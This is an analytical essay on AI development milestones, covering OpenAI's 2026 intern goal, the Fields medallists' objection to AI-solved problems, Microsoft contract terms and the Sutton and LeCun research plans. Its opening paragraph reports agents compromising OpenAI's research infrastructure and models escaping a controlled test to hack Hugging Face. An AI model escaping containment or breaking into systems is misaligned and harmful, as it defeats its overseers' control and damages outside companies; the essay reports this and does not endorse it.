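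OpenAI met its date despite stopping some of its training that summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. OpenAI's post links the pause to an incident in which, according to Engadget, OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities led to further restrictions.

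The restrictions mainly shifted computing power to other models. In the week after 7 August, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training jobs OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decline, so the total fell by only about 2%. Pausing one model therefore does little to slow a company's whole programme, and OpenAI says that discussions about the pace of AI should consider where the freed computing power goes.

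The August restrictions also show that milestones can serve a different purpose. OpenAI's safety policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and requires stricter security when there is evidence that a model may have crossed one. Such a threshold is useful if it reveals the danger early enough, even if it isn't a step toward AGI and doesn't predict what comes next.

### What a goal met on time shows

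A company that judges its own success can judge it leniently. Gear Live (2026) notes that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI had reached the goal by its own metrics. When Altman posted the goal in October 2025, he described the intern as running on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, but the 2026 definition does not include this detail.

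The definition covers what the intern can do, but not how often it must succeed. By that wording, a system "can" do three-day tasks whether it finishes one in ten or nine in ten. OpenAI's figure for human intervention is for tasks of up to eight hours, although the definition includes tasks that take a few days. These gaps don't make the announcement false, since the definition allows for human direction and real interns need plenty of it. But another company could read the definition more strictly and conclude from the same evidence that OpenAI had missed its goal.

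The announcement still has some value as a test. Altman publicly named the date eleven months ahead, and OpenAI would have found it hard to claim success if its agents could still do only ten-minute jobs. The company also published figures that count against it, including those on planning and human intervention.

The goal was fairly safe to set. In August 2025 METR estimated that GPT-5 had an even chance of finishing software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recently about every four. By September 2026, the slower trend gives about 8 hours and the faster one about 22, or nearly three working days. OpenAI's goal therefore required the faster trend to continue, but not a new kind of system. Researchers already had coding agents and knew ways to improve them. In Levin and Maas's terms the company was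 on the runway, and Stanley and Lehman could describe the intern as only one stepping stone away.

The March 2028 goal of an automated researcher is harder to reach by extrapolation. Suppose that agents could reliably handle three-day tasks in September 2026. Eighteen months later, they would handle tasks of about 18 working days under one of the same two trends and about 68 under the other. But a researcher also has to choose which problem is worth two months of work, and the trends cover only tasks that somebody else has chosen. OpenAI now describes the automated researcher as one that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, but does not say how much supervision it would need or how large the advances would be.

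The company could settle this well before the date by publishing a sample of projects, a pass rate and a limit on human help, and by asking outsiders to grade the results. DARPA took a similar precaution after the argument over Harpy.

### The Fields medallists' objection

Two days after announcing its intern, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and many mathematicians objected to companies using their field as a milestone. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The medalists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but argue that the companies' push to solve them as a benchmark harms mathematics, because a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

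Mathematicians have long used famous problems to measure how well they understand a subject. When people solved one, they usually had to find a new idea, which others then explained, simplified and eventually put in textbooks. A solution was therefore good evidence that understanding had grown. An AI system can now produce a solution that nobody yet understands. The medallists add that companies rush to announce results without properly explaining the new methods or giving enough credit to earlier work. They also fear that mass-produced answers will use up the problems from which students learn.

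*Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) gives a childhood example of how much a person can learn from a problem without solving it. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The differences between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant, *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*). He came no nearer to a proof and would have scored zero if judged only on whether he had proved the theorem, but the work helped him understand polynomials when he met them at school.

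Gowers agrees with the medallists about the value of such attempts but declined to sign. He argues that some mathematicians want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others have the opposite priority. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and doesn't want to tell the problem-solvers that their attitude is wrong. His reply weakens the claim that mathematics has one primary goal, but it does less to address the worry about students, since even a keen problem-solver needs problems to practise on.

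Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the objections will last. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he notes that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and that some long human proofs are too much for any one person to absorb. He thinks it would be a discovery in itself if famous problems turned out to be easy for machines. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but blames mathematicians too. He argues that universities have rewarded people for decades for the number of papers they publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing results.

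AI companies and mathematicians disagree partly because they want different things from the milestone, so they can reach different conclusions about whether a result was a success and both be right. A company can learn a lot about its model from an open problem, since there is no published solution to memorise. The same result may be worth much less to mathematicians if nobody can explain the ideas behind it.

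OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they preferred to form an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Gowers and Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration. Hairer says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality. OpenAI told mathematicians that the group would give them "a voice in how we move forward", according to WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026).

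AGMAI surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies and published its recommendations within days. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. If they continue anyway, they should cite earlier work, publish the prompts and costs, have proofs checked by computer where possible, and pay for the work of understanding the results. They should also say how they chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. Reporting failures would help with any benchmark, because ten successes in twenty attempts are much stronger evidence of ability than ten in a thousand.

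In its October release, OpenAI gave the total number of problems it had tried and said it had drawn on the advisers' recommendations, but it refused to stop testing. Its reason, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, was that evaluating internal models speeds up the development of tools for science. The Association for Human Mathematics, a new group of concerned mathematicians, called the release of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM, 2026).

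### Money, contracts and expectations

Companies have reasons to keep a milestone even when scientists doubt its value. A clear goal gives thousands of employees the same priority, and a success is good publicity. Hindustan Times describes mathematics as an unusual form of marketing for both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI says it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. OpenAI therefore chose its target partly because of a competitor's choice, much like what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the goal lottery.

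OpenAI also reused the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about why customers spend more as AI improves. It had warned in the original post that the figure was hard to interpret, but readers of an argument about spending are more likely to take it as a measure of what they would get for their money.

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI attached legal consequences to AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, its licence covered only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when AGI had arrived. The board could therefore end Microsoft's rights to later technology. The reported threshold of $100 billion in profits gave the two companies something they could count, although profit is a strange measure of intelligence.

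OpenAI and Microsoft revised the terms twice. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models from after AGI, but OpenAI would stop paying it a share of revenue once the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 they removed that condition, so OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a total limit, whatever its technology can do. Greg Brockman's statement in September that for him AGI was here therefore did not affect the payments.

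The change suggests that AGI was a poor trigger in a contract. A date and a sum of money leave much less to argue about, and neither company has to persuade a panel that a machine is or isn't generally intelligent.

Milestones also shape what the public expects. The Decoder reports that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck regards new proofs by the company's models as evidence that they have moved from recombining old knowledge to producing new mathematics. That is a reasonable inference about mathematics. Boston Review criticises a broader inference, often repeated in the press, that mathematics is the next step in an inevitable progression to AGI. A new proof does not show that the steps must come in a fixed order or that the remaining ones will follow.

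Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before the declaration. By September he objected to the companies' aims, because he saw them increasingly racing to build powerful, autonomous AI whatever its value to society.

### The plans of Sutton and LeCun

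Some prominent researchers think the companies have chosen the wrong stages and have published plans of their own. Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski set out the Alberta Plan in 2022. They want an agent that learns throughout its life from its own experience, with no separate period of training before people use it.

The plan has twelve steps. Researchers first work on a system that keeps learning to predict from features they supply, and then on one that finds useful features itself. Later steps add choosing actions and planning with a model of the world. Near the end, the system invents its own subtasks, learns a skill for each and uses these skills in its plans. In the last step, the system helps a person think and decide.

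Sutton's steps are problems for the people designing a machine, unlike Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni's levels, which are lessons for the machine itself. Sutton and his co-authors write that researchers will often depart from the order of the steps and can usefully start at any of them, and they give no dates. The plan therefore divides the work while leaving room for people who disagree about where to begin.

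The plan has already drawn attention to a weakness that ordinary tests can miss. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained standard networks on 2,000 image tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the same as a simple network with no hidden layers. The networks had gradually lost their ability to learn, the opposite of the gradual learning GoodAI wanted. Resetting a few little-used units at a time largely prevented the loss. In August 2025 Sutton presented Oak, a design for the plan's later steps, but it depends on a reliable way for deep networks to learn continually, which the early steps have yet to provide.

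Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory when Mikolov and colleagues wrote their roadmap there, proposes starting with video instead of text. He argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they lack a good model of the physical world. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a machine with separate parts for perceiving, remembering, choosing actions and predicting their results. Its predictions leave out needless detail, so from video of a road it should predict that a car is about to turn, but not how every leaf on the trees will move.

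LeCun's plan is mostly a design, so its milestones are working parts and it has no timetable. Meta made some progress on one part in 2025, when it trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan the movements of robot arms that picked up and placed objects in laboratories it had no data from. These tasks are far simpler than housework. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, and in March 2026 his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised about $1.03 billion.

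Neither plan has produced a machine that rivals language models at conversation or mathematics. Both focus on abilities those models still lack, so they could be valuable even if LeCun and Sutton are wrong about the limits of language models. LeCun's funding also shows that some alternatives to the dominant approach can still attract money. But he and Sutton have each won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and an unknown researcher with an equally unusual plan would probably find it much harder to raise a billion dollars.
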